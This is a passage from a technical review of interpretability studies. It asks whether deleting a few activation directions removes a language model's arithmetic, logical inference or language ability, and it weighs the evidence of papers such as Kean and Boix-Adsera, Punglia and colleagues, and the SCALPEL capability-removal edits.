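August is the eighth month, so the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 rather than counting around the calendar. Later layers turn 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result from this question into a plain addition problem, the model tended to write 14 or sometimes 114. It sometimes wrote 114 because 14 and 114 share the same position on every circle. The periods they found were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, all of which divide 100.

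On month questions that Llama had answered incorrectly, the same method produced the right sum 63% of the time. Llama can often add correctly and then name the wrong month, so a deletion that damaged only the conversion from sum to month would look like a loss of arithmetic.

At layer 18, Feucht and colleagues identified 28 feed-forward neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that write strongly into the answer subspace. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other feed-forward neurons to zero lowered it to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that each compute the sum for one period. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the activation. For questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the neurons use one weighted sum for the starting point and the other for the number of steps, which gives the kind of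 product that rotation requires. For plain addition, both weighted sums respond to both operands, so the exact method is less clear.

For addition, then, the operands and the answer are low-dimensional. The operation can also be compact, as the 28 neurons show, but deleting directions from the residual stream doesn't remove those neurons. It removes either the numbers they add or their result. The operation is less concentrated in GPT-J, where Kantamneni and Tegmark needed 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, for the model to solve 80% of its problems with the rest held at their averages.

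Multiplication is less compact, even in its results. To work out 47 × 6, one can multiply 7 by 6 to get 42, write the 2 and carry the 4, then add the 4 to 4 × 6 to get 28, for an answer of 282. Juan and colleagues found traces of both intermediate results in Gemma. The units product (42) had its strongest influence around layer 36, while the 28 had a weaker influence spread over later layers. The layer 36 directions for the units product also matched those for multiplication less and less in later layers. Deleting directions fitted at one layer would therefore probably remove only part of the calculation.

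## Does logical inference depend on one or two directions?

Judging an argument only requires a model to decide whether the conclusion follows, while adding two numbers requires it to produce one answer out of many. Kean and Boix-Adsera found that this judgment depends on two directions in Qwen3-8B and one in Gemma-4-12B. They were looking for a counterpart to a network in the human brain that specializes in abstract formal reasoning, and they suggest that language models have a similar core machinery for logic. Deleting these directions has the effect they report, but most of the evidence suggests that it removes the result of the inference and leaves the inference intact.

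### Four kinds of argument

Each test item consists of a rule, a fact and a conclusion. The model must answer 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. With the rule "If the lamp is old, then it is red", the items take four forms:

| Form | Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The lamp is old. | The lamp is red. | Yes |
| Modus tollens | The lamp is not red. | The lamp is not old. | Yes |
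| Denying the antecedent | The lamp is not old. | The lamp is not red. | No |
| Affirming the consequent | The lamp is red. | The lamp is old. | No |

The two invalid forms are common fallacies. Under this rule every old lamp is red, but a new lamp may be red too.

Kean and Boix-Adsera wrote 10,720 such items, using 14 ways to phrase the rule. In half of them, the second part of the rule is negative ("then it is not red"), so the word "not" in the fact doesn't reveal the form. They searched for directions using 11 of the phrasings, then tested those directions on three sets of 256 items. The first set had new content. The second used the three remaining phrasings, such as "whenever" or a statement that one group is a subset of another. The third replaced the content words with invented ones, so that knowledge of the world could not help.

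### The minimal viable subspace

The researchers use the search described earlier to look for the subspace that, when kept, best preserves the model's next-token probabilities at a given layer and rank. The minimal viable subspace is the smallest one that preserves enough of the model's accuracy. The researchers then delete this subspace from the intact model and repeat the tests.

The search doesn't require correct answers, because its target is the intact model's output. It can miss a smaller subspace that would have worked, so the rank it finds is an upper bound on the rank needed.

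Kean and Boix-Adsera ran the search at 15 depths in each model and highlight a rank-2 subspace at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen and a rank-1 subspace at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. Averaged over the two models, accuracy on the three test sets was 0.97 to 0.99 before any change. Deleting the subspace lowered it to 0.50 or 0.51, which is chance. Keeping only the subspace left it at 0.96 to 0.99.

Deletion had little effect on how well the models answered general-knowledge questions from MMLU, recalled which of two words had appeared in a list, or multiplied one-digit numbers. It also had little effect on a version of the Stroop test, in which the model must name the ink color of a word such as "RED" and ignore its meaning. When the models continued passages from Wikipedia, their next-token probabilities barely changed.

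Retention, by contrast, lowered performance on the control tasks to chance or below. This is weaker evidence that the subspace is specific to logic, because retention discards nearly everything in an activation, and most tasks would fail after that regardless of what the subspace carried.

Kean and Boix-Adsera do not report deleting random subspaces for comparison, but this hardly matters at such low ranks. Running the same search on another yes-or-no task and deleting the directions it finds would be more useful, because it would show whether each judgment has its own directions or several judgments share them.

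### Why the rank falls with depth

The rank needed to preserve the judgment falls as the layers go deeper. The four argument forms suggest why. Let a be 1 if the fact concerns the "if" part of the rule and −1 if it concerns the "then" part. Let s be 1 if the fact affirms that part and −1 if it denies it. The argument is valid exactly when a × s = 1:

- modus ponens: 1 × 1 = 1
- modus tollens: −1 × −1 = 1
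- denying the antecedent: 1 × −1 = −1
- affirming the consequent: −1 × 1 = −1

In the first layers, the model has to keep enough of the wording to work out which part of the rule the fact concerns. Once it has a and s, it needs only the two directions that carry them. A linear probe still can't read validity from those directions, because the valid cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have the same average as the invalid ones, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A nonlinear part of some layer has to multiply a and s. After that, one direction can carry the result, and the model no longer needs the rest of the argument to answer.

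Kean and Boix-Adsera's probe results fit this account. The probes became more accurate through the middle layers for all three properties: which part the fact concerns, whether the fact affirms or denies that part, and whether the argument is valid. They were nearly perfect by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a similar change in a model that completes patterns of the form ABA or ABB. The researchers trained probes on one pattern and tested them on the other, where the correct symbol has a different role. In layers 0 to 4, the probes always tracked the symbol's role, A or B, but from layer 7 on they always tracked whether it was the correct answer.

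The work that leads up to the answer is spread much more widely. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3-8B and three other models the truth values of A and B and asked for the value of an expression such as "not A or not B". Replacing activations with averages did the most damage in early layers for the facts, in middle layers for the expression, and in late layers for the final query. Information also moved from the stated truth values to the end of the expression and then to the end of the query. In the Qwen models, silencing the attention heads that look up facts or pass information along lowered accuracy much more than silencing random heads.

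Some of the measured fall in rank may come from the search method. From layer 6 of Qwen onward, a single entry of the activation accounts for 99.98% of the variance. At layers 6 to 14, the search got stuck at an error of about 0.69 regardless of rank, which is the error a coin flip would have when compared with a model that is sure of its answer. When Kean and Boix-Adsera forced the subspace to include two fixed entries, the error at layer 6 fell from about 0.67 to 0.0034. A high rank in the early layers may therefore mean only that the search failed to find a smaller subspace.

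### Inference or verdict

This kind of search can find directions that only carry an answer the model has already computed. Here the answer is either "1" or "2", which a single number can represent.

The order of the layers in Qwen is strong evidence that the deletion removed only the result of the validity computation. A probe could read validity almost perfectly at layer 21, which the deletion at layer 22 cannot affect. The edited model therefore still computes validity and then loses the result. When arguments are plotted along the two deleted directions, a straight line also separates the valid ones from the invalid ones.

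The result for Gemma is less clear, because the deletion at layer 21 came before validity was fully readable at layer 24. In a rank-2 subspace from about the same depth, Gemma's activations cluster by argument form, so the single direction may carry something that the model still needs to turn into a verdict. Rank is also the number of directions per token, and Kean and Boix-Adsera keep or delete the subspace at every token. A rank-1 subspace can therefore hold one number at the end of the fact and another at the end of the conclusion, and later layers could combine the two. Deleting the direction only at the last token would help show whether the verdict was already present at that token.

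*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) suggests that models represent the verdict "valid" much as they represent "true". The researchers computed a validity direction as the average difference between activations for arguments that a model called valid and ones it called invalid. They computed a truth direction the same way, from single statements that the model called true or false, such as "Some dogs are canines". In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64. The validity direction had a similarity of −0.17 to 0.13 with the directions for two unrelated judgments, whether a request is harmless and whether one term is more general than another.

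Adding or subtracting the validity direction in late layers reversed nearly all of Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts. The truth direction could also reverse verdicts about validity, even though judging whether a single statement is true requires no premises or deduction. The models' mistakes also suggest that they confuse validity with truth. Qwen2.5-32B recognized every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of those with a false one. However, Kean and Boix-Adsera's tests used invented words, so their directions cannot carry only what the model believes about the world.

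The effect on multiplication is also easier to explain if the deletion removed a verdict. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, identified the 0.1% of neurons that matter most for each of 46 tasks in six models. Disabling the neurons for one task in arithmetic, logic or computer code lowered accuracy on other tasks in that group by 32.0% on average, and on tasks outside the group by 3.0%. If Kean and Boix-Adsera had deleted machinery that logic shares with arithmetic, accuracy on multiplication should also have fallen. But their models may recall one-digit products such as 4 × 9 instead of calculating them, in which case this control would miss some damage to calculation.

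Three further tests would help settle the question. A refitted probe could show whether validity is still readable after layer 22. Asking the edited models whether simple statements are true would show whether the deletion removed a broader sense of "this holds". The models could also be asked to draw the conclusion themselves. If a model is told that old lamps are red and that this lamp is old, and it can still name the lamp's color, then it can still make the inference.

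### The answer labels

The subspace the search found at the last layer tested in Qwen had little to do with logic. Deleting it lowered accuracy on two-option MMLU questions to 0% when the answers were 1 and 2, but didn't change accuracy on the same questions when the answers were A and B. Guessing would give 50%, so Qwen had probably stopped writing either digit. This is the problem described earlier, where deleting the direction that separates two answer tokens near the output layer ruins any task that uses those tokens. In Gemma, accuracy fell in both formats, but more with the digits.

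The retention results show the same change in layers closer to the output. From layer 26 of Qwen onward, keeping only the two "logic" directions also preserved the ability to tell English sentences from strings of invented words. From layer 30 onward, it also preserved word recall. Both tasks use the answers 1 and 2.

The middle-layer result passes this check, because deletion at layer 22 did not hurt performance on MMLU questions that used the same digits as answer labels. But Kean and Boix-Adsera changed the labels only on MMLU, not on the logic items. A more direct test would be to have the model answer 2 when an argument is valid.

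Other studies find that models attach the answer to its label late. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B and a smaller Llama model on questions with four lettered options. Just after the last option, a probe could predict which option the model would choose, even if the researchers had shuffled the letters. A probe could predict the letter itself only near the point where the model had to write it.

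Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, kept the material the same and changed the wording of the question. They trained a probe on the final layer to read whether one statement follows from another, and scored it by how often it ranked a positive case above a negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored only 0.504 on the negative version of the question. Its score rose to 0.827 once they removed its sensitivity to a small subspace, typically of eight directions, that tracks how the model must phrase its answer.

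In a related test of whether a proposed answer is correct, the question's wording barely affected the probe's score halfway through the models (0.781 to 0.786). At 90% of the depth, the probe scored 0.813 for the ordinary question and 0.632 for the negative one. Kean and Boix-Adsera made their deletions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, 61% of the way through, and layer 21 of Gemma, 44% of the way through, so they probably deleted a judgment not yet tied to particular answer words.

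### Reasoning in several steps

One control task, PrOntoQA, also requires deduction. It gives rules about invented categories and asks questions that take one to three steps to answer. For example, if all blickets are daxes and Mira is a blicket, is Mira a dax? Both deleting the logic subspace and keeping only that subspace lowered accuracy. Qwen's result is hard to interpret because the intact model scored only 73.6%, and guessing gives 50%. Gemma's result doesn't have this problem, because the intact model scored 98.9%.

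The loss when only the subspace is retained shows that chains of deduction need information outside it. The loss when the subspace is deleted could mean that each step uses the same machinery as a one-step argument, or it could come from the question format, because PrOntoQA requires a verdict on a statement, as the logic items do. In the controls that Kean and Boix-Adsera name as spared, the model must choose between options or write a number. Telling sentences from nonsense also requires a verdict, so the effect of deletion on that task would help separate the two explanations.

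Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, used a larger subspace for written proofs, made up of 32 directions along which a model's activations for a proof in English best matched those for the same proof in symbols. Amplifying the activations along these directions while the model reasoned raised accuracy by 1.6 to 11 points across five models and four benchmarks, including PrOntoQA. The result doesn't show how many directions multi-step logic needs, because they set the number in advance and amplified the directions instead of deleting them.

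Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, deleted directions from models that reason in writing. They trained probes to read how deep a step lies in a hierarchy of steps and how far apart two steps are. When they deleted the distance directions from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, it failed 5.49% of the grade-school mathematics problems it had originally solved, compared with 2.75% when they deleted a random subspace of the same rank. The model had originally solved 91.0% of 400 problems, so these percentages amount to only about 20 and 10 problems. Deleting the depth directions as well lowered the failure rate to 4.40%, which also suggests that much of the difference is noise.

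The effect was much larger in an older chat model of the same size, which lost 33.77% of its correct answers, compared with 6.23% after deleting a random subspace. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the older model's shorter chains of reasoning are more fragile. Their figures count only answers that were right before the deletion, so they leave out any wrong answers that the deletion corrected. In a test on finding the common ancestor of two items in a tree, the reasoning model kept 51.5% of its right answers after the deletion, compared with 72.7% after deleting a random subspace. But it also corrected a third of its wrong answers, and its overall accuracy stayed at 40.2%.

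Neither model's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to zero, whereas accuracy in judging a one-step argument fell to chance. The subspaces are not equivalent, since Dawes and colleagues chose theirs to describe the structure of the reasoning and Kean and Boix-Adsera chose theirs to preserve the answer. A model that writes out its steps can also reread them, so it does not have to pass everything through one layer's activation at a single token.

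A model that reasons in writing may still depend on one or two directions for its final verdict. Bertolazzi and colleagues could reverse verdicts along a single direction just as effectively after the model had reasoned in writing. If the logic directions were deleted from such a model, it might therefore still write a correct argument but then guess the verdict. Kean and Boix-Adsera tested their models only without written reasoning, so this has yet to be tried.

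## Can language identity be deleted from a model?

A multilingual model can recognize the language of a text, which needs a concept; choose the language of its answer, which is a disposition; and use the vocabulary and grammar of each language, which is a capability. These can fail separately. *LinguaMap* (2026) distinguishes models that give the right answer in the wrong language from models that stay in the right language but fail tasks they can do in English. Researchers have deleted directions to hide the language of a text and to change the language of an answer, but it is much less clear whether anyone has deleted the ability to use a language.

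### Languages as averages

Gonen and colleagues used 20 rounds of INLP, the repeated deletion of probe directions, to hide which of 15 languages a token in multilingual BERT came from. They then clustered the activations and scored how well the clusters matched the languages. In the last layer, the score was 80.5% for the intact model, 90.4% when they kept only those directions, and 11.4% when they deleted them.

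Deleting language subspaces changed the language of the model's predictions more than their meaning. For words in English sentences, 78.3% of the model's top ten predictions were English. This fell to 41.4% when Gonen and colleagues deleted the subspaces from both the activations and the output vectors. For the word "mother", the intact model's predictions included "father" and "mary", while the edited model's included "mother" in Dutch, Russian, Greek and German. But the experiment didn't show that the language subspace is small, because 20 rounds of INLP, at up to 15 directions each, could delete up to 300 of the 768 directions.

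In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) found that languages differ mostly in their average activation, which is a reason to expect language identity to occupy a small subspace. They compared 88 languages in XLM-R, a model trained on 100 languages. The activations for one language typically spread over 335 dimensions, but after subtracting each language's average, these dimensions were nearly the same for every language. In layers 6 to 11, the remaining difference between two languages was comparable to a rotation of less than five degrees. Shifting activations from one language's average to another's, and projecting them onto the second language's subspace, raised the share of predicted tokens that were in the second language's vocabulary from 10% to 47%.

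The averages of 11 languages can differ along at most ten directions, just as three points always lie in a plane. A subspace built from these averages therefore has a low rank however the model stores language, so its low rank is not evidence that it contains everything the model represents about language.

*Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, first presented in 2022) deleted such a subspace from vectors that represent whole sentences. The paper tested whether the vector closest to a sentence's own belonged to its translation. Averaged over 36 languages, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 44.6% in multilingual BERT and from 57.7% to 65.1% in XLM-R. It barely changed in LaBSE, which was already at 95.5% because its developers had trained it on translated sentences.

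On a harder task, a version of multilingual BERT had to find the answers to a question among candidates in 11 languages. Deleting language identity raised its ranking score from 23.4 to 45.9. Subtracting each language's average did almost as well, at 44.7, but that method requires knowing the language of each sentence. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to erase language from a stronger model's sentence vectors. Scores rose markedly on a few of 28 translation-matching tasks, changed by less than 0.01 on over half, and never fell by more than 0.01.

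Retrieval is an easy test for deletion because it only compares the final vectors. When a researcher deletes directions inside a model that is writing an answer, later layers must compute on the altered vectors.

### Removing language to improve reasoning

In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of projection to ten models while the models solved problems. They hypothesized that signals about the language interfere with reasoning, which is largely the same in every language. They weakened the language subspace in the middle layers and restored it in the upper layers so that the model could still answer in the language of the question.

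On MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school math problems in each of 11 languages, average accuracy rose in all ten models, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. The share of answers in the right language mostly stayed the same or rose. Stronger deletion made the models answer in English more often, and deletion in the upper layers sharply reduced the share of answers in the right language.

The model with the largest average gain, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained to reason, also improved on the English problems, from 79.2% to 84.8%. It's unclear why English should benefit so much if the edit helps by making other languages more like English. Punglia and colleagues also report that the released code chooses the strength of the edit separately for each language, using a score that gives accuracy twice the weight of answering in the right language. If Zhao and colleagues made that choice on the same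 problems they report, some of the gain is luck, since a single problem is worth 0.4 points.

### What the subspace contains

Punglia and colleagues examined these subspaces in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, in English and machine-translated into ten other languages, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. They built the subspace in two ways. The first, MEAN-SVD, uses the differences between the 11 language averages, as Xie and Zhao did. The second, DIFFPCA, subtracts the average over all translations of a problem from each of that problem's activations, scales the results to equal length, and finds their principal components.

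They then measured how much of the difference between two translations of a problem lies inside the subspace, as a share of squared length. The share was lowest in layers 51% to 67% of the way through the models. The table gives the shares at those layers for problems from MGSM, which they had not used to build the subspaces. It also gives the accuracy of probes at identifying the language after a deletion. Guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

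| Model | Share in 10 directions, MEAN-SVD | Share in 10 directions, DIFFPCA | Old probe after rank-10 MEAN-SVD deletion | Refitted probe, lowest in any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% | 35.2% | 35.7% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.2% | 24.3% | 99.7% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 24.0% | 29.6% | 94.6% | 99.9% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 32.8% | 39.5% | 33.7% | 99.9% |

Ten random directions would hold about 0.3% of the difference between translations, so the subspaces do capture some of it, but more than half lies outside them. The subspaces are also less specific to language than they seem. The ten directions along which activations vary most, found without using language labels, held 26.5% of the difference in R1-Distill and 34.6% in GLM, slightly more than MEAN-SVD. In the other three models, deleting these directions disabled the old probe about as badly as deleting the language subspaces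 did. So an old probe's failure is poor evidence that a deletion targeted language.

The refitted probes could still identify the language almost perfectly, even after the deletion of 100 DIFFPCA directions. Deleting all ten MEAN-SVD directions makes the 11 averages equal on the data used to compute them, so by the theorem in *LEACE* the probes should fail on that data. Punglia and colleagues computed the averages on MATH but ran the probes on MGSM, where the averages probably still differed somewhat after the deletion. Their result shows that deleting a subspace found on one set of texts may not hide language in another, but not that ten directions fitted to MGSM would fail too.

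Complete linear erasure seems possible in other models. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports that, in models that match pictures with captions, LEACE reduced a linear probe's accuracy at identifying the caption's language from at least 99% to chance. The models' accuracy in finding the right caption changed by at most 1.5 points, about as much as after deleting a random subspace of the same rank.

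### Right answers in the wrong language

Punglia and colleagues also tested 37 versions of the reasoning edit on Qwen2.5-7B. The standard version removes 30% of the language component at each of ten middle layers and strengthens it in the last eight layers, at every token of the prompt. They counted how many answers were correct, how many were in the language of the problem, and how many were both. The table compares the unedited model with the version that had the highest accuracy and the version that had the most answers meeting both conditions.

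| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| 10 directions, half the standard dose | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| 1 direction, standard dose | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

With the ten-direction edit, the model solved more problems but often answered in another language, so fewer answers were both correct and in the language of the question. Only three of the 37 edits raised the share of answers that met both conditions. The one-direction edit seems to help slightly, but Punglia and colleagues selected it from the 37 using the same problems on which they report its score.

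Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the limit on response length rather than from better reasoning. Punglia and colleagues cut off each response after 512 tokens, and the unedited model reached this limit on 78.8% of the Telugu problems and 36.8% of the Bengali ones. The same explanation usually takes fewer tokens in English, so a model that switches to English may score higher because it finishes more of its responses within the limit.

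Punglia and colleagues tested whether changing the language of the prompt could raise accuracy without any edit. They kept each problem in its original language but put the worked examples and the cue for the answer in English or Chinese. Across nine other languages, English examples raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered the share of answers in the right language by 64.7 points. Chinese examples raised accuracy by 3.4 points and lowered that share by 95.5 points. These responses had a limit of 1,024 tokens, so the gains aren't directly comparable with those from the edits. Still, a gain of a few points doesn't require removing anything from the activations.

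Combining English examples with an explicit instruction to answer in the problem's language largely stopped GLM-Z1 from answering in the wrong language. In one run, the share of answers that were correct and in the right language rose from 70.4% with the original prompt to 72.5%. In a second run, it fell from 73.8% to 72.0%, so the combination had no clear benefit beyond restoring the right language.

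### Choosing the language of the answer

The drift toward English suggests that the edits act on the choice of language. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separated this choice from the content of the answer. They took sentences that the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B translates well in one language pair and badly in another. They copied the activation at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time.

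When the good run was a translation into English, copying its activations at layers 15 to 16 into the bad run switched the output to English. An activation from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, and so did adding the difference between the average activations of the good and bad runs. The signal for English therefore acts like a single direction independent of content. Copying did not transfer content until layer 17. On reading-comprehension questions, copying the activation from the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying from a different question gave about 26%, close to guessing.

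In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) deleted a single direction that separates English from Chinese in the 24-layer model Qwen3.5-2B. Deleting it at the last layer reduced the share of Chinese characters in responses to Chinese prompts from 89.0% to 17.6%, and the model mostly wrote English instead. Deleting it in early and middle layers had no effect. However, adding a large multiple of the direction at layer 18 made the model answer English prompts almost entirely in Chinese, while a random direction of equal size had little effect. Later layers can apparently recover the language after a deletion but cannot cancel a large addition of the direction.

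The last-layer result is an example of the collapse described earlier, which happens next to the output, since English and Chinese answers use different tokens. The deletion replaced the component with its average over English and Chinese text. The model then answered in English, so English seems to be its default.

Models may differ in how easily one direction controls this choice. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that adding one direction switched Qwen and Llama models between English and Chinese but never worked in Gemma-3-4B, and concludes that the linearity of language depends on architecture. Qian and Scherrer's result for Gemma suggests another explanation. They computed their direction from activations, while *Perturbation Probing* used the difference between output vectors. That difference may not match the direction Gemma's middle layers use.

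Turning off neurons can also change the language of an answer without making it incoherent. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues turned off the neurons for one widely used language after another while models answered English questions. The models then answered in the next most probable language. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), turning off 1,000 neurons sometimes produced sensible answers in a different language, such as Chinese answers to Japanese questions.

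### Deleting the ability to use a language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, came closest to deleting a language ability. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each language, the team picked the two dictionary directions that were most active on its text compared with text in other languages, and deleted them from one layer at a time. The models became much worse at predicting text in that language, while their predictions for other languages changed far less. Deleting the French directions also affected Spanish at some layers, because the two languages shared a direction there.

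Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, found the directions by a different method and got a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B. The effects were generally larger in later layers. The exception was English, whose directions could be deleted with almost no effect at most layers.

Both groups measured loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Loss can rise even if the model's ability is unchanged. Suppose a model gives the right French word a probability of 0.5, and a deletion moves 90% of the French words' probability to English words without changing the relative probabilities of the French words. The right word now has a probability of 0.05, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 3.00. But the model can still choose among French words as well as before. If the probabilities were recomputed over French words alone, they would be the same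 before and after the deletion.

Another experiment by Deng and colleagues suggests that their directions encode this sort of expectation. When they put Spanish words before a French noun, the noun's activation rose along the Spanish direction and fell along the French one. Activation along these directions therefore depends on the language of the surrounding passage as well as on the word itself.

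*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that zeroing language-specific weights causes selective damage. Zeroing the weights shared by all the languages damaged text prediction far more. Zeroing weights removes parts of the computation itself, so it could delete an ability more directly. However, it is not a low-rank deletion, and the measure is again how well the model predicts text.

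To show that a deletion removed French, researchers would need to test comprehension and production separately. The model should fail to translate French into English or to answer English questions about a French passage. It should also fail to continue a French text, even when it can choose only among French words. It should keep its Spanish and Italian. Deleting a random subspace of the same rank should leave its French intact. A probe might still detect French after the deletion, since recognizing a language doesn't require understanding it.

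None of these studies showed this with a low-rank deletion. Punglia and colleagues' results suggest that their partial edit left comprehension largely intact. When they weakened ten directions at every token of the prompt, Qwen2.5 solved slightly more of the problems in 11 languages than before.

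## How common is collapse when many capabilities are tested?

The studies of reading, refusal, arithmetic, logic and language each began with a capability the researchers picked, so they can't show how many others would behave the same way. Finding that out requires applying one method to a list of capabilities. A few recent studies come close, although they change weights, attention heads or neurons instead of deleting directions from the residual stream.

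### Twenty-four trained edits

In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) tried to remove 24 abilities, one at a time, from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with 1 billion parameters. They tested the model on questions that each have a right and a wrong answer, such as "honey" and "milk" for what bees make. The score is the share of questions on which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores 50%.

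The method leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains an addition to it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here A takes r weighted sums of the matrix's input, B turns them into r output directions, and α sets the strength. This is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune a model with little compute. Fu and colleagues used r = 2 for seven matrices in each of the model's 16 layers. "Rank 2" therefore means two directions in each of 112 matrices, a much larger change than deleting two directions from one layer. Training lowers log p(right) − log p(wrong), while penalties keep the additions small and nearly inactive on ordinary text.

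They measured side effects by perplexity and by the average share of correct written answers across all 24 tasks. Perplexity is e raised to the model's average loss. A perplexity of 11 means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 11 tokens. The unedited model had a perplexity of 11.1 and averaged 49.7% correct. The table shows nine of the 24 edits.

| Removed task | Accuracy on it | Perplexity after | Average over all tasks after |
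|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100.0% → 0.0% | 11.1 | 51.6% |
| Dialogue | 82.5% → 0.0% | 13.6 | 41.3% |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% → 19.4% | 11.2 | 48.0% |
| Logical reasoning | 93.9% → 51.5% | 11.3 | 46.0% |
| Common sense | 94.9% → 56.4% | 12.4 | 37.9% |
| Translation | 82.5% → 57.5% | 11.1 | 51.3% |
| Language generation | 100.0% → 77.8% | 50.6 | 41.5% |
| Classification | 76.9% → 74.4% | 11.3 | 43.4% |
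| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% → 75.0% | 11.0 | 51.9% |

The mean loss over the 24 tasks was 25.9 points, and the median was about 18. Three tasks lost 75 points or more. Five changed by less than 5 points, including spatial reasoning, which improved. Each task had only a few dozen test questions, so small changes are weak evidence of a real effect.

Some edits damaged nearly every capability. The edit targeting language generation more than quadrupled perplexity, and those targeting memory and reading comprehension raised it to about 18 and 17, respectively. The edit targeting common sense lowered the average score the most. The edit targeting classification lowered that average by 6.3 points but lowered the classification score by only 2.6. Fu and colleagues suggest that tasks such as dialogue and language generation rely on broad, shared circuitry.

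They also compared ranks on five tasks. The table gives the loss in points. "Names" is the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name, as in the earlier example of Mary and John.

| Rank | Translation | Common sense | Names | Moral reasoning | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 28 | 44 | 34 |
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 43 | 28 | 20 |
| 4 | 13 | 3 | 25 | 31 | 27 |
| 8 | 15 | 3 | 25 | 28 | 20 |

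Fu and colleagues take the weaker results at ranks 4 and 8 as evidence that capabilities occupy few dimensions. But a rank-8 edit can reproduce any rank-2 edit by leaving six of its directions at zero, so the weaker results must come from training. One likely cause is the factor α/r. If α stayed at 16 throughout, this factor fell from 16 at rank 1 to 2 at rank 8, so the same training produced a weaker edit.

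The losses also depend heavily on the setup. At rank 2, the score for moral reasoning fell by 28 points here and by 75 in the run on all 24 tasks, while the score for analogies fell by 20 points here and by 4.5 in that run. In a test on six models from different developers, edits targeting common sense lowered accuracy by 10 to 38 points.

### Removing an ability or teaching failure

A model that had lost arithmetic would rank the right answer above the wrong one about half the time, but the edited model never did. It must therefore still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, unless the wrong answers share some recognizable pattern or the scoring counts ties as failures.

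The training goal makes such a reversal likely. Fu and colleagues describe the aim as making both answers equally probable, but their printed formula keeps rewarding shifts toward the wrong answer even after it becomes more probable than the right one. For example, consider a network with a single weight, W = 1, that outputs W × y, where the activation y is 1 or −1. Adding −1 to W makes it 0, which deletes the signal. Adding −2 makes it −1, so the network always gives the wrong answer, although y is still fully available. Both edits have rank 1, but deleting a direction can produce only the first, while training can produce either.

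Training can also find a shortcut unrelated to the ability. In four of the five moral questions that Fu and colleagues print, the right answer is "yes". If that holds for the whole set, an edit that makes "no" more likely would ruin the score without affecting any moral judgment.

In the paper's examples, the right answer may still have been more likely than the wrong one. The paper reports p(right) − p(wrong), which fell from 0.923 to 0.000 for translating "sun" into German. Both answers could have become equally likely, or both could have become very unlikely. If their probabilities were 0.0004 and 0.0001, the difference would also round to 0.000, even though the right word would be four times as likely as the wrong one.

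A refitted probe or a random edit of the same rank and size would help tell these cases apart, but Fu and colleagues report neither. They also don't give the share of correct written answers for each removed task, which would show whether the model that scored 0% on mathematics could still write a correct sum. They acknowledge that the two-dimensional edit may not be the only or the smallest one that works. The results show that a small change to the weights can make a model fail many tests, but not where the tested abilities are.

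### Limiting the rank of the weights

In computer security, the principle of least privilege gives each user only the access that a task requires. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, apply it to a model's weights. They write a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces in a fixed order and use only the first g of them:

W(g) = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + b_g a_gᵀ

A model's operator could then choose g for each request. Cutting a finished model's matrices this way badly damages its predictions, so Rauba and colleagues fine-tune the pieces first. Each training step uses the full rank and one lower rank picked at random.

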